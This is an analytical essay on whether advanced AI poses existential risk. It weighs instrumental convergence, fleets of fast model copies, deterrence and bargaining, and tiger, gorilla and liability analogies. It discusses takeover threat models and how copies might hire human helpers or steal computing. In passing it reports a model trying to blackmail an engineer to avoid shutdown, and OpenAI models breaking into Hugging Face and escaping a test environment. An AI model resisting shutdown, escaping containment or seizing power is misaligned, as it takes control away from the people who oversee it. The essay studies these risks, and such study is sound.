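A machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips, and keeps checking its count, has reason to be cautious. If it is 99.9% sure of the count and total control would make it 99.99% sure, a takeover is worth attempting only if it is more than 99.9% certain to succeed. Such a machine is therefore dangerous only if it can seize the solar system with almost no risk of failure.

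Convergence is therefore most worrying for machines with open-ended goals. Grace adds that the goals must also be long-term. Someone who cares only about winning her current timed chess game has no reason to spend the afternoon raising money to improve chess-playing. Most of the work people want from AI takes days or years rather than centuries, though nobody knows whether training for short tasks reliably produces short-term goals.

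The calculation also assumes that the machine compares every option by one fixed standard, as an expected-utility maximiser does. Grace describes systems that push towards a goal without doing this. Such a system might try to make Walmart profitable as a person would, with business plans and sales forecasts, and never consider taking control of customers' brains. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that convergence scenarios usually give the machine one overriding goal, while evolved agents such as humans balance many. The paper also claims that truly intelligent AI must be equally flexible, but this relies on a rich notion of general intelligence. A machine with only instrumental intelligence could be as single-minded as its designers or training made it.

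*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends convergence without assuming that goals are random. It derives the incentive from an agent's need to persist, whatever its goal is. But it concedes that a prediction requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction.

### Whether the smarter side wins

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor, argues that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that intelligence is only one source of it. People have always extended their power with tools and organisations, and they can use AI in the same way. On this view, an advanced AI would be up against institutions with AI tools of their own rather than unaided people. Those institutions would decide what the system can access, monitor it and keep the means to stop it.

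Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the effects of AI to come slowly, as laboratories invent methods, companies turn them into products, people try them out, and organisations gradually change how they work. Narayanan stresses the large gap between a good model and a useful product. For example, even a very capable model cannot run an electricity grid until somebody connects it to one. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI.

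*AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that gradual effects do not make AI a normal technology in the relevant sense. Leaded petrol took decades to spread around the world and still poisoned people. Slow adoption gives institutions time to act, but someone still has to show that they would notice the danger and that their controls would work on a system that looks for ways round them. The model that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone connecting it, although OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards.

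Another argument for calm, made by the writer Richard Hanania, is that beyond a certain point, greater intelligence brings little extra advantage. An adviser to a government at war, for example, may lack information that no amount of thinking can supply, and chance may spoil the best plan. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that progress comes from many small innovations spread across an economy, and that one system is therefore unlikely to outgrow all the others combined.

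Grace calls the room for improvement in a task its "headroom". Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, and a superintelligence probably could not forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. She expects more headroom in contests, where a player only has to be better than the opponent.

Chess ratings show how much a lead in skill matters in a contest. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rank players, gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>), where d is the difference in rating and a draw counts as half a point. The expected score is about 76% with a lead of 200 points and 99% with a lead of 800. Returns diminish only because the stronger player is already winning nearly every game. A struggle for power is also a contest, so a limit on how well anyone can plan doesn't guarantee that people could compete with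 advanced AI.

Skill decides chess games partly because both players start with equal pieces. Even a grandmaster can lose to a decent club player after giving up a queen, and a machine without money, legal rights or allies would start at a much greater disadvantage. Grace argues that advantages like these often outweigh intelligence. By the rough estimates she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, does not run the world, and elephants do not rule gnats despite being more intelligent.

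More fundamentally, she argues that human power comes mainly from society. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge and institutions that millions of other people built. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists who ever lived. By this reasoning, a machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would probably not invent better weapons than everyone else combined.

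This corrects a common mistake in the argument for existential risk, that of treating an AI that surpasses the best individual as if it surpassed humanity. But the difference does not protect people for long. Grace herself thinks AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing society's written knowledge and at coordinating with one another. A hundred thousand copies of a model working together are more like the Manhattan Project than like Alice, and their power would depend on whether anybody gave them computers, laboratories and money.

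### Power that people hand over

People might do so because the systems are useful. Alexander made this reply to Pinker, and Narayanan seems to accept part of it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan apparently expects company heads to leave most or all of their big decisions to AI.

Suppose a bank lets a model recommend which loans to approve. The staff agree with nearly every recommendation for a year, then stop reading them closely. After five years, nobody left at the bank can assess loans. The directors can still switch the model off, but then they would have to stop lending, and competitors that kept their models would take the bank's customers. Each step made sense for the bank, and the model never tried to gain anything.

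Grace sees an obstacle to this because people do not understand what AI systems want or how they will behave. A cautious employer may therefore prefer a slightly worse worker whom it can trust. The obstacle is real, but it shrinks with every year that a system performs well, even though a system hiding its aims would also perform well. Grace also imagines distrusted but very persuasive machines that plead for power as an oppressed minority.

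Another of her counterarguments is relevant to this route. Most of the argument for existential risk still seems to work with "corporation" in place of "superhuman AI". Corporations pursue goals that do not match everyone else's, and together their employees can do far more than any individual. Yet corporations have not destroyed humanity. If the reason is that they consist of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign, then that protection will weaken as companies replace their staff with AI.

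Delegation would not be an existential catastrophe as long as people could reverse it. But it would give the machines resources that the theorems do not show they would have. It would also change the earlier calculation, because a system that already ran the banks, factories and power stations might have a very good chance of taking over. Even a modest goal could then make the attempt worthwhile.

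### Which links hold

Researchers have proved only the narrowest claims. Turner and colleagues show that, in certain environments, most reward functions make it best for a perfect agent to avoid shutdown. In Tarsney's model, agents with random goals tend to choose options that include everything the alternatives offer and more. Both results concern instrumental intelligence, not general intelligence or test scores.

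Money, computers and its own survival would plausibly be useful to a capable system with an open-ended goal, and people will plausibly hand over a great deal of power to AI systems for good commercial reasons. Pinker's point about evolution does not count against either claim.

The step from there to existential catastrophe requires assumptions its proponents often leave unstated. The machine would need an open-ended, long-term goal and would have to pursue it consistently, even though its developers were trying to train something else. It would also have to expect a takeover to succeed, and it, or many copies of it, would have to be stronger than organised humans with their own AI tools. Grace thinks enough of these uncertainties could turn out badly to make existential risk a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anybody could find catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

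## The comparison with a dangerous person

If human power comes mainly from society, as Grace argues, one more clever being should not be much of a threat to society. The world already has more than eight billion intelligent beings, a few of them both brilliant and malicious, and none has ended humanity. Many sceptics therefore see a human-like machine as just another clever being.

*Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) makes the best case for this view. Deutsch, a physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, holds that all minds create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. A machine that could do this would be a person, and it would be dangerous "exactly as humans are". If it grew up with full rights among decent people, it would probably turn out decent. Deutsch also expects a fanatical machine to be a poor planner, because forcing a creative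 mind towards a single purpose makes it worse at dealing with surprises. In a conversation with Pinker, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch guessed that at most one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society.

Deutsch's argument is about general intelligence, so it offers little reassurance about a machine with only instrumental intelligence, which might never question its purpose. Even if he is right about minds, an artificial person would be software, and the reassuring record on dangerous people comes from people with bodies.

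### What holds a dangerous person back

A gifted engineer who wants to destroy civilisation has one body, so she can be in only one place and the police can lock her up. She might have spent 25 years learning her trade, and she can work perhaps 2,000 hours a year, or twice that if she is obsessed. She is probably afraid of prison. Most of her skill will be lost when she dies.

She also needs help, and this may be the most important limit on her. If she recruits 50 accomplices, and each independently has a 5% chance of going to the police, the chance that they all keep quiet is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%.

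Deutsch's guess implies that up to 80 people alive today are serious dangers to society. Limits like these help explain why they have not killed everyone else. AI could loosen the limits without having any aims of its own. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is that superintelligence would confer great power and make dangerous technologies easier to build, whether or not a machine ever goes rogue. An AI that obeyed everybody would give each of these people expert help without the risk that human experts would report them to the police.

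An AI with bad aims of its own would escape several of the limits directly. The speaker in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk, points out that giving it first required being born, growing up, going to school and living for a while. A copy of a trained model skips all this because it starts with everything the original learned. Copies might also pool what they learn at work, a possibility that the research group Epoch AI raises in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*

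Copying also changes the risk of betrayal by accomplices. Someone who recruits 50 people takes 50 separate chances of being betrayed, but 50 copies of one model in the same situation will tend to make the same decision. If there is a 5% chance that the model would inform on the plot, there may be about a 95% chance that no copy does. This uniformity would protect people if the model refused to take part, since nearly every copy would then refuse. Copies also might not cooperate with each other. If each cared about its own survival, they could compete for the same chips.

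The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Deutsch quotes, doubted that anyone could punish a being that can restore itself from a recording. Deutsch replies that a running copy needs hardware, so the original has to share its possessions with the copy. He adds that a court could fine a criminal machine, and he compares the machine's backup copies to the underlings a gangster boss sends to take the blame. Fines could work on a machine that has to buy its computing time legally. The gangster comparison is weaker, because police can cripple a gang by arresting its boss, whereas any copy of a model can replace any other. A stored copy can also be kept for years at almost no cost.

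### Ten thousand copies

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model that is as able as a skilled person and thinks ten times as fast. The copies don't sleep, so each one runs for all 8,760 hours of the year. Together they do

10,000 × 10 × 8,760 = 876,000,000

human-equivalent hours of work. At 2,000 hours per working year, that is about 438,000 working years in a single year.

This figure overstates what the copies could achieve, because many tasks cannot be split. A project might involve 10,000 hours of work that can be done in any order, another 1,000 hours in which each step depends on the one before, and a three-week wait for parts. The ordered steps would take one fast copy 100 hours and the wait would take 504, so the project would last about 25 days. It would take under seven minutes if the copies could divide all 11,000 hours evenly and skip the wait. A lone engineer would need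 more than five years, but a firm with a few hundred staff could finish in about seven months. The copies' lead over an organisation is therefore much smaller than their lead over a person. Most of their lead over an organisation comes from speed, since 100 copies would take only about ten hours longer than 10,000.

Coordination may be a further limit. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a July 2026 analysis by the economist Phil Trammell, who argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may be limited by how well their work can be divided, coordinated and recombined.

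Copies also share blind spots, and even models from different companies do. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

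*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of r between every pair, their average is as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. However large n is, that number stays below five when r = 0.2 and below 1.3 when r = 0.77. Copies of a single model would presumably make even more similar errors, although different instructions can give them some variety.

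A blind spot matters less in work where one success is enough, such as searching a program for a way to break in. But it helps the copies' opponents, because a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the others.

### What the copies still need

Every running copy needs computing hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, using the most advanced models. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects one leading company to be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Both estimates are far above 10,000 copies, but the chips' owners can switch a model off or refuse to run it.

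In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a debugging task that takes a software engineer an hour would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. At that rate, 876 million hours of work would cost between $0.9 billion and $8.8 billion. Epoch AI has since found that the cost of a given level of performance on its benchmarks falls about thirteenfold a year, which would reduce the total to between $70 million and $670 million after one year. A large company could easily pay that, but an escaped model would have to earn or steal the money, or hijack the chips, without anybody noticing.

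The copies would need robots or people to do anything physical. The 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* suggests that they could recruit human allies with money, threats, lies or sincere promises. Each helper could inform on them, so the copies would face part of the engineer's problem. Their problem would be smaller than hers, though, because someone who rents out a warehouse or assembles a part need not know what it is for.

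The copies would also have to wait for experiments, as Pinker pointed out to Aaronson. Even experiments run on computers would limit them, because, as Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out, AI researchers and their experiments compete for the same chips. If a company is already short of chips for experiments, and its AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of its best human researcher, the company should run no copies of the AI.

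### A country instead of a person

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) compares advanced AI to a country instead of a dangerous person. He describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works by itself for days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

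He asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of 50 million such geniuses appears, who think ten times as fast as anyone else. The adviser would worry that the country might be hostile. Even if its people obeyed orders, terrorists might hire them as mercenaries or a dictator might own them. A peaceful country could still cause mass unemployment, or change the world too fast for other societies to cope.

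Amodei's geniuses are far more able than ordinary people, but the Cold Takes essay assumes only that each AI is as capable as a person, so its argument also addresses sceptics who expect nothing beyond human-like intelligence. It estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI's actual hardware was lower, at about seven million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. This estimate counted only tasks that AI could already do.

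These numbers are too large for "one more clever person" to be the right description. But a country in a datacentre differs from an ordinary country because it runs on hardware that people own, supply with electricity and can switch off. The AI systems in it mostly work for different customers and have no common cause unless training happens to give them one. To explore what would follow, the Cold Takes essay assumes that AI systems coordinate against humanity.

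Amodei thinks the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. It would not need bodies, in his view, because it could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars or build new machines. But he does not think training must produce a wish for power. Models absorb many human-like motives from their training text, and he criticises pessimists for picturing a machine with one narrow goal. He is more worried that some models will turn out strange in ways nobody predicted, and that a few of these will be persistent and destructive. This seems a better reason for concern than the size of the country, since 50 million well-meaning geniuses would be no threat unless somebody misused them.

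### Why nations seldom destroy one another

Countries with conflicting aims usually manage to live with one another. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, a commentary published in December 2025, uses this fact against the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. They had argued that AI systems would come into conflict with people, partly because companies will build them to serve some people's interests over others'. Svarc replies that states also make long-term plans, favour their own citizens and get into serious conflicts, but nobody would conclude from this alone that powerful states will destroy humanity. That conclusion would require a concrete mechanism, such as nuclear weapons in the hands of leaders likely to use them.

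Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have some sympathy with the point but offer two replies. One is that they are considering thousands of years, over which states might well cause an extinction-level disaster. This is true, but the risk in the near future could still be small. A steady risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 63% over a thousand years but only 1% over ten, so this reply cannot support a figure like Hubinger's.

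Their better reply is that peace between states depends on deterrence, which works only when each side can seriously hurt the other. People may have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* offers some historical support, comparing a superintelligence to the Normans, who used a small initial base to take lasting control of England, and to the European states that negotiated among themselves to divide Africa. In both cases the stronger side took power without exterminating the population, and most African countries regained their independence in the twentieth century. The examples therefore support a fear of disempowerment more than of extinction, and they don't settle whether disempowerment would be permanent.

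In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers the more even contest between humanity and AI of roughly human-level power. He uses a standard model in which war wastes resources, so both sides can gain from a deal. Suppose they are fighting over something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each side, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than 40.

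Deals can still fail, and Goldstein thinks that several of the usual causes are especially likely here:

- The sides may disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. An AI that puts its chances at 80% will demand at least 70. People who think the odds are even will want at least 40, and the two demands add up to more than 100.
- Power may shift. If the AI's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 90% next year, it could then demand 80, whatever it promises now. People might start the war themselves while they still had an even chance.
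- The sides may find it hard to limit the fighting. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, but an AI may have neither.

Goldstein does not apply the model to systems dramatically stronger than humanity, because they would have no need to bargain with us, just as people who step on ant-hills have no need to bargain with the ants. Even if such a system did bargain, peace would be little comfort. In a dispute over a stake worth 100, an AI that had a 99% chance of winning a war and would lose 1 by fighting would accept no less than 98. If the stake were control of the world's future, humanity would lose it even without a war.

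### Defenders with AI of their own

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to use AI to defend against dangerous AI. These defenders would start with advantages, because they own most of the chips and can use a new model to search their own software for flaws before releasing the model to anyone else.

Cappelen and his co-authors describe a simple model in which having many AIs is safer than having one. If a superintelligence has a 60% chance of sharing human values and only one exists, humanity has a 60% chance of surviving. If many exist, about 60% of them will be on humanity's side. As long as the two camps bargain instead of fighting, the friendly AIs should end up with roughly 60% of the resources, and humanity survives. But they add that the camps might fight, that misaligned AIs might find it easy to destroy humanity despite the friendly ones, and that friendly AIs might be weaker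 because making them safe reduces their abilities.

The model also assumes that whether one AI turns out well or badly is independent of how the others turn out. If every company used much the same training method and it had a hidden flaw, nearly all the AIs might be misaligned together, and having many would be no safer than having one. Evidence that models share mistakes makes this worry more plausible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one set of tests and 60% in another, at least about double the rate expected by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on their errors more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow, just as people come to rely on AI to check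 AI. These results are about answers to test questions, so they are only indirect evidence about goals, but they are more direct evidence about whether one AI would notice another's mistakes.

The Cold Takes essay dismisses the hope for a balance of power because AIs might side with one another against humans. This is possible, but several of the obstacles Goldstein describes to a deal between people and AI would also hinder an alliance among AIs. They too would have to judge one another's strength and trust promises while their power was changing.

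### How far the comparison holds

The comparison with a person is a good one for a single system of roughly human ability, running at human speed on hardware its owner controls. Such a system would need money and helpers, would make mistakes, and would face a society with far more knowledge and resources than it had.

The comparison with a dangerous person becomes misleading well before any single copy of an AI is cleverer than a person. Thousands of fast copies are more like a large organisation, and millions are more like a state, so a society's experience with lone criminals is a poor guide. If the copies together became much stronger than organised humanity, no human comparison would fit, because no person, firm or country has ever been that powerful.

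This affects which remedies make sense. Deutsch wants to give artificial people full human rights and a place in the culture. Goldstein suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, which would give them a reason to cooperate whatever their goals were. Such offers can work only while a machine gains more from cooperating than from taking what it wants. Goldstein therefore also proposes measuring AI systems' abilities more carefully and capping their growth. To keep the balance of power, the cap would have to cover how many copies there are and how fast they run, as well as how clever each one is.

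## The comparison with dangerous and displaced animals

Both sides of the debate also use animal comparisons, which lead to opposite conclusions. In the tiger comparison, AI is a strong and unpredictable animal that cleverer humans keep in check. In the gorilla comparison, humans are the animal, and they survive only as long as a cleverer AI allows it.

### Hinton's tiger cub

Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he compared people to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. He repeated the comparison in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), adding that the cub "can already blackmail you", because a language model had tried to blackmail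 an engineer who was going to turn it off. He put the chance that AI kills us all within 20 years at about 20%, but called such numbers gut feelings.

Someone who plays with a tiger cub for three months without getting scratched has learned very little about how it will behave when it weighs 200 kilograms. Similarly, a weak AI system may behave well only because it has no better option, so its good behavior is poor evidence of how a stronger system would behave. But people fear tiger cubs because they have seen grown tigers, and nobody has seen what today's models will grow into. Growth alone is no cause for alarm, since Labrador puppies grow too. To find out whether more capable models will be dangerous, we need evidence about how developers train the models and what the models then do.

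Hinton told an audience in Shanghai that the owner of a tiger can only train it not to attack or get rid of it, and that people can't get rid of AI (Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). Zoos lock their tigers up instead, which works because a tiger can't pick a lock or bribe a guard, however strong it is. The equivalent for AI is a sealed test environment, and OpenAI's model got out of one in the summer of 2026.

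A grown tiger is stronger than its keeper but no better at planning, so it is a poor model of what Hinton fears most. He illustrates that fear by telling people who wonder what life is like when you are not the cleverest to "ask a chicken", according to *We Built the Tiger Cub. Now What?* (AQ, 2025).

Hinton proposes giving AI something like a mother's instincts. In TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*, he describes a mother and her baby as the only case we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. This claim is a little overstated, since company directors often employ engineers cleverer than themselves. The bigger difficulty is that mothers care because of evolution, not because of anything their babies did. Developers would have to achieve the same result by training, and Hinton admits nobody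 yet knows how.

### Who pays when the tiger escapes

vLex's *Section 12.54 Strict Liability* (2016), citing a Missouri case from 1857, explains that the keeper of a wild animal must pay for the harm it does, even if he took care to lock it up and did not know it was dangerous. Lawyers call this strict liability because the victim need not prove fault. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, gives the example of a farmer whose pet wolf escapes and kills two of a neighbour's chickens. The farmer owes the neighbour for the chickens even if the wolf had always been tame. A dog's owner, under the traditional rule, is strictly liable only if he knew that this particular dog was dangerous.

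In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should apply strict liability to the development of the most advanced AI systems, as they do to keeping a tiger or blasting with dynamite. Under the ordinary rule, a victim has to show that the developer was negligent. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to everybody else. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, so a company that ran all the standard safety tests would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Strict liability would give the company a reason to consider the whole risk before it released a model. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also supports strict liability, on the ground that developers admit they do not know what their own systems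 can do.

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, thinks it would be a mistake to apply the lion tamer's rule to all AI, because an AI-enabled treadmill is not as dangerous as an AI demolition robot. Henderson adds that negligence and product liability have long coped with new technologies, and that no current theory of liability justifies a separate system for harms by AI. Where AI could cause a catastrophe, Henderson would rather have legislation written for that danger. The point about treadmills does not count against Weil, who wants strict liability only for frontier systems. The animal rule already makes a similar distinction between wolves and dogs.

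A more serious problem is that the rule works best when people know roughly what harm the dangerous thing will do. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that dynamite is highly dangerous but does harm only within predictable limits. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) adds that strict liability assumes a keeper who can control the danger. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers adapting the UK's Animals Act 1971 to AI agents and meets the same difficulty with misbehaviour that nobody could foresee. These are good reasons to doubt that the legal rule fits AI, but they don't show that AI is safer than a tiger, because an animal is more dangerous when its keeper can neither predict nor control it.

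Liability also fails when the harm is large enough. Nobody can sue over human extinction, and a company that has gone bankrupt loses nothing more if the damage doubles. Weil therefore proposes that courts impose extra damages for near misses, in which a system does limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would kill a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, for a total of $10 trillion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, extra damages of $10 billion for each would cover the whole risk. If there are only ten, the extra damages would have to be $1 trillion each, which would bankrupt almost any company. Weil accepts that the scheme depends on frequent near misses, and a system that waited until it could win would produce very few.

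The rule also depends on knowing who the keeper is. In *Python Hunting*, Stone and Stone compare abandoned AI machines, such as driverless taxis, with the Burmese pythons of the Florida Everglades. Pet owners and breeders probably released the first snakes, but nobody knows which people did it, so there is no one to sue. Stone and Stone cite research that found raccoon and opossum numbers had fallen by 99%, while rabbits have effectively disappeared. Florida now pays hunters to kill pythons but still seems unable to control them.

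An abandoned taxi stops when its battery runs down, but pythons feed themselves and breed. A model that could copy itself and steal computing time would be more like the pythons. No single tiger could threaten humanity, but a population of animals that nobody can recapture might do lasting damage over a wide area without being especially clever, as the pythons have.

### Gorillas

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their future depends mostly on what people do. Bostrom made this comparison in a 2015 radio interview. He said that humans have power over other animals because of their intelligence, so machines more intelligent than humans could be very powerful relative to us. Russell calls this "the gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He observes that the ancestors of today's gorillas also accidentally gave rise to the human line, which has been bad for gorillas.

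The comparison applies even if the machine hates nobody. People clear forests for timber and farmland, and some hunt gorillas for meat, but hardly anyone wants gorillas to disappear. The comparison also covers the possibility that humans lose control but survive. Conservationists have helped the number of mountain gorillas grow from about 600 in the late 1980s to more than 1,000, but that recovery also depended on human decisions.

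In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Brock (2026) objects that the gorilla comparison makes listeners picture helplessness without establishing which abilities would make us helpless. The podcasts he criticises move from "better at a task" to "generally smarter" to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing". Brock is right that each step needs its own evidence. The gorilla example shows only that one species can end up at the mercy of another. A stronger conclusion requires identifying what gave people power over gorillas and showing that a machine could have it too.

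### Plants, cats and emus

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine Noema in 2023, deny that the answer is intelligence. They point to the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. They also argue that species depend on one another rather than forming a hierarchy with the most intelligent at the top. Psychologists may find a *g* factor among primates, but a high score gives a species no authority over the others.

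The plants show that a species can cause extinctions without intelligence, but intelligence may still give an advantage. If anything, the example suggests that more kinds of AI could be dangerous, because a fairly stupid system might also change the environment in ways that people could not survive. Defenders of the gorilla comparison add that most species differ too little in intelligence for it to outweigh poison, speed or numbers. Humans are the exception, and the defenders expect a superintelligence to be another.

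Richards and his co-authors have a better argument about how extinctions happen. They say that one species eliminates another by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing its surroundings, and that AI today does none of these to us. It depends on people for electricity and chips. A superintelligence would presumably see this and protect us, as we have reason to protect the plants that make our oxygen. They grant that it might decide people were unnecessary if machines ran everything from mining and shipping to power stations and chip factories. But they expect that degree of automation to take a long time and to give people many chances to step in.

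AI's dependence on people is a good reason not to expect sudden extinction, since a machine that killed its suppliers would soon stop running, but it is a much weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge. Humans depend on chickens for food and keep more than 20 billion of them, yet the chickens have no say in how they live. Mutual dependence could likewise keep humans numerous while leaving them no control over their future, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

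In his 2016 talk on Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski doubts that intelligence is enough to control even a pet. Stephen Hawking's intelligence would not have helped him get an unwilling cat into its carrier, he argues, and an AI on a server could not physically move the cat either. Einstein was able-bodied, but he would have had to use force, and the cat might have resisted him successfully. Cegłowski's last example is Australia's "Emu War" of 1932, in which soldiers with machine guns tried to shoot the emus that were damaging farmers' crops. The birds scattered and the army gave up.

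MIRI replies that Hawking could have paid somebody to catch the cat, and that an AI with an internet connection could do the same. Krook describes a more recent example, RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for errands. In February 2026 an agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Some users call the site a scam, so the example illustrates how such hiring could work but doesn't show how common it is. MIRI also argues that people are easier to influence than cats, because they can understand an offer, a threat or an argument.

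MIRI says of the emus that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side, because it can change its methods. Later events support this. The soldiers killed fewer than 1,000 birds, but the authorities then turned to bounties, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 of these in six months of 1934. Even so, emus are still common on the mainland. No one waged a campaign against the dwarf emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island, but they died out within a few decades of the arrival of European sealers, who ate them and burned their habitat.

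### How people have caused extinctions

The island emus are more typical of human-caused extinctions than the Emu War is. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) maps the large mammals that disappeared between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. Losses were lightest in Africa, where animals had lived beside humans and their relatives for a very long time, and heaviest in Australia and the Americas, where modern humans were the first humans to arrive. Climate made little difference except in Eurasia. These correlations can't show exactly what people did, and some researchers still give climate a larger role.

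New Zealand provides clearer evidence because its extinctions are recent. Polynesian settlers arrived around the thirteenth century and found moa, flightless birds of which the largest weighed more than 200 kilograms. *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (Holdaway, Allentoft and colleagues, 2014) combined radiocarbon dates with population models and concluded that hunting and habitat destruction wiped out the birds within about two centuries, when the islands had at most a few thousand people. Moa bred so slowly that people could wipe them out by killing a few more each year than hatched.

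Changes to habitats now do more damage than hunting. The 2019 global assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, ranked changes in land and sea use as the largest direct cause of recent damage to nature, followed by hunting, fishing and logging, then climate change, pollution and invasive species.

Few of these losses were deliberate. Tasmania's government did pay more than 2,000 bounties for thylacines, the striped marsupials that farmers blamed for killing sheep, and the last known one died in 1936. But people have tried much harder to get rid of rats and have failed almost everywhere except on islands. So a wish to exterminate a species is neither necessary nor sufficient for its extinction. This supports Russell's point that a machine could do harm without malice, but not the idea that a machine would succeed just because it was cleverer and wanted to.

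Individual intelligence also explains less than the gorilla comparison suggests. Human brains were at least as large 50,000 years ago as they are now, yet people then had no chainsaws and posed little threat to a gorilla's forest. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantities and causes, but far better on social tasks, such as copying a solution somebody had shown them.

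Unlike a toddler, a grown engineer can reason in ways that no ape can. But the engineer learned most of that from other people, which fits Grace's view that human power comes mainly from society. Intelligence was still essential, because no other ape has built up nearly as much knowledge. People gained power over gorillas through their ability to learn from one another, which millions of them used over thousands of years.

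### What either comparison would require

The tiger comparison would hold for an AI system that could do serious damage but was worse than its keepers at planning, could not copy itself or recruit help, and was roughly predictable. Such a system could still be superhuman at one task and get top scores in many tests. Bars, insurance and careful keepers would be reasonable precautions, as they are with tigers, and the system would not be an existential risk.

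For the gorilla comparison to hold, AI systems would have to match what made humanity powerful, not just one person's intelligence. They would need to build up knowledge faster than people and their tools could, and pass it on among themselves. They have a head start because they can be copied and are trained on much of what people have written. They would also need control of factories, energy and land that people could not take back, and aims that left little room for human interests. Instrumental intelligence would be enough for all of this.

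People can now design AI systems, test them, supply their power and switch them off, whereas the gorillas' ancestors had no such control over the first humans. This advantage lasts only while people are willing to use it and the systems cannot prevent them.

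## The comparison with atomic weapons

People who warn about AI compare it to an atomic bomb at least as often as sceptics do. The comparison ought to suit the sceptics who call AI a device that does harm only through its users or by accident, because a bomb has no aims of its own. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that the comparison has prevailed over at least fifty rivals, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. People use it to convey the size of the danger, to ask whether a project should stop because of a small chance of ruin, to describe a race, and to argue for international control.

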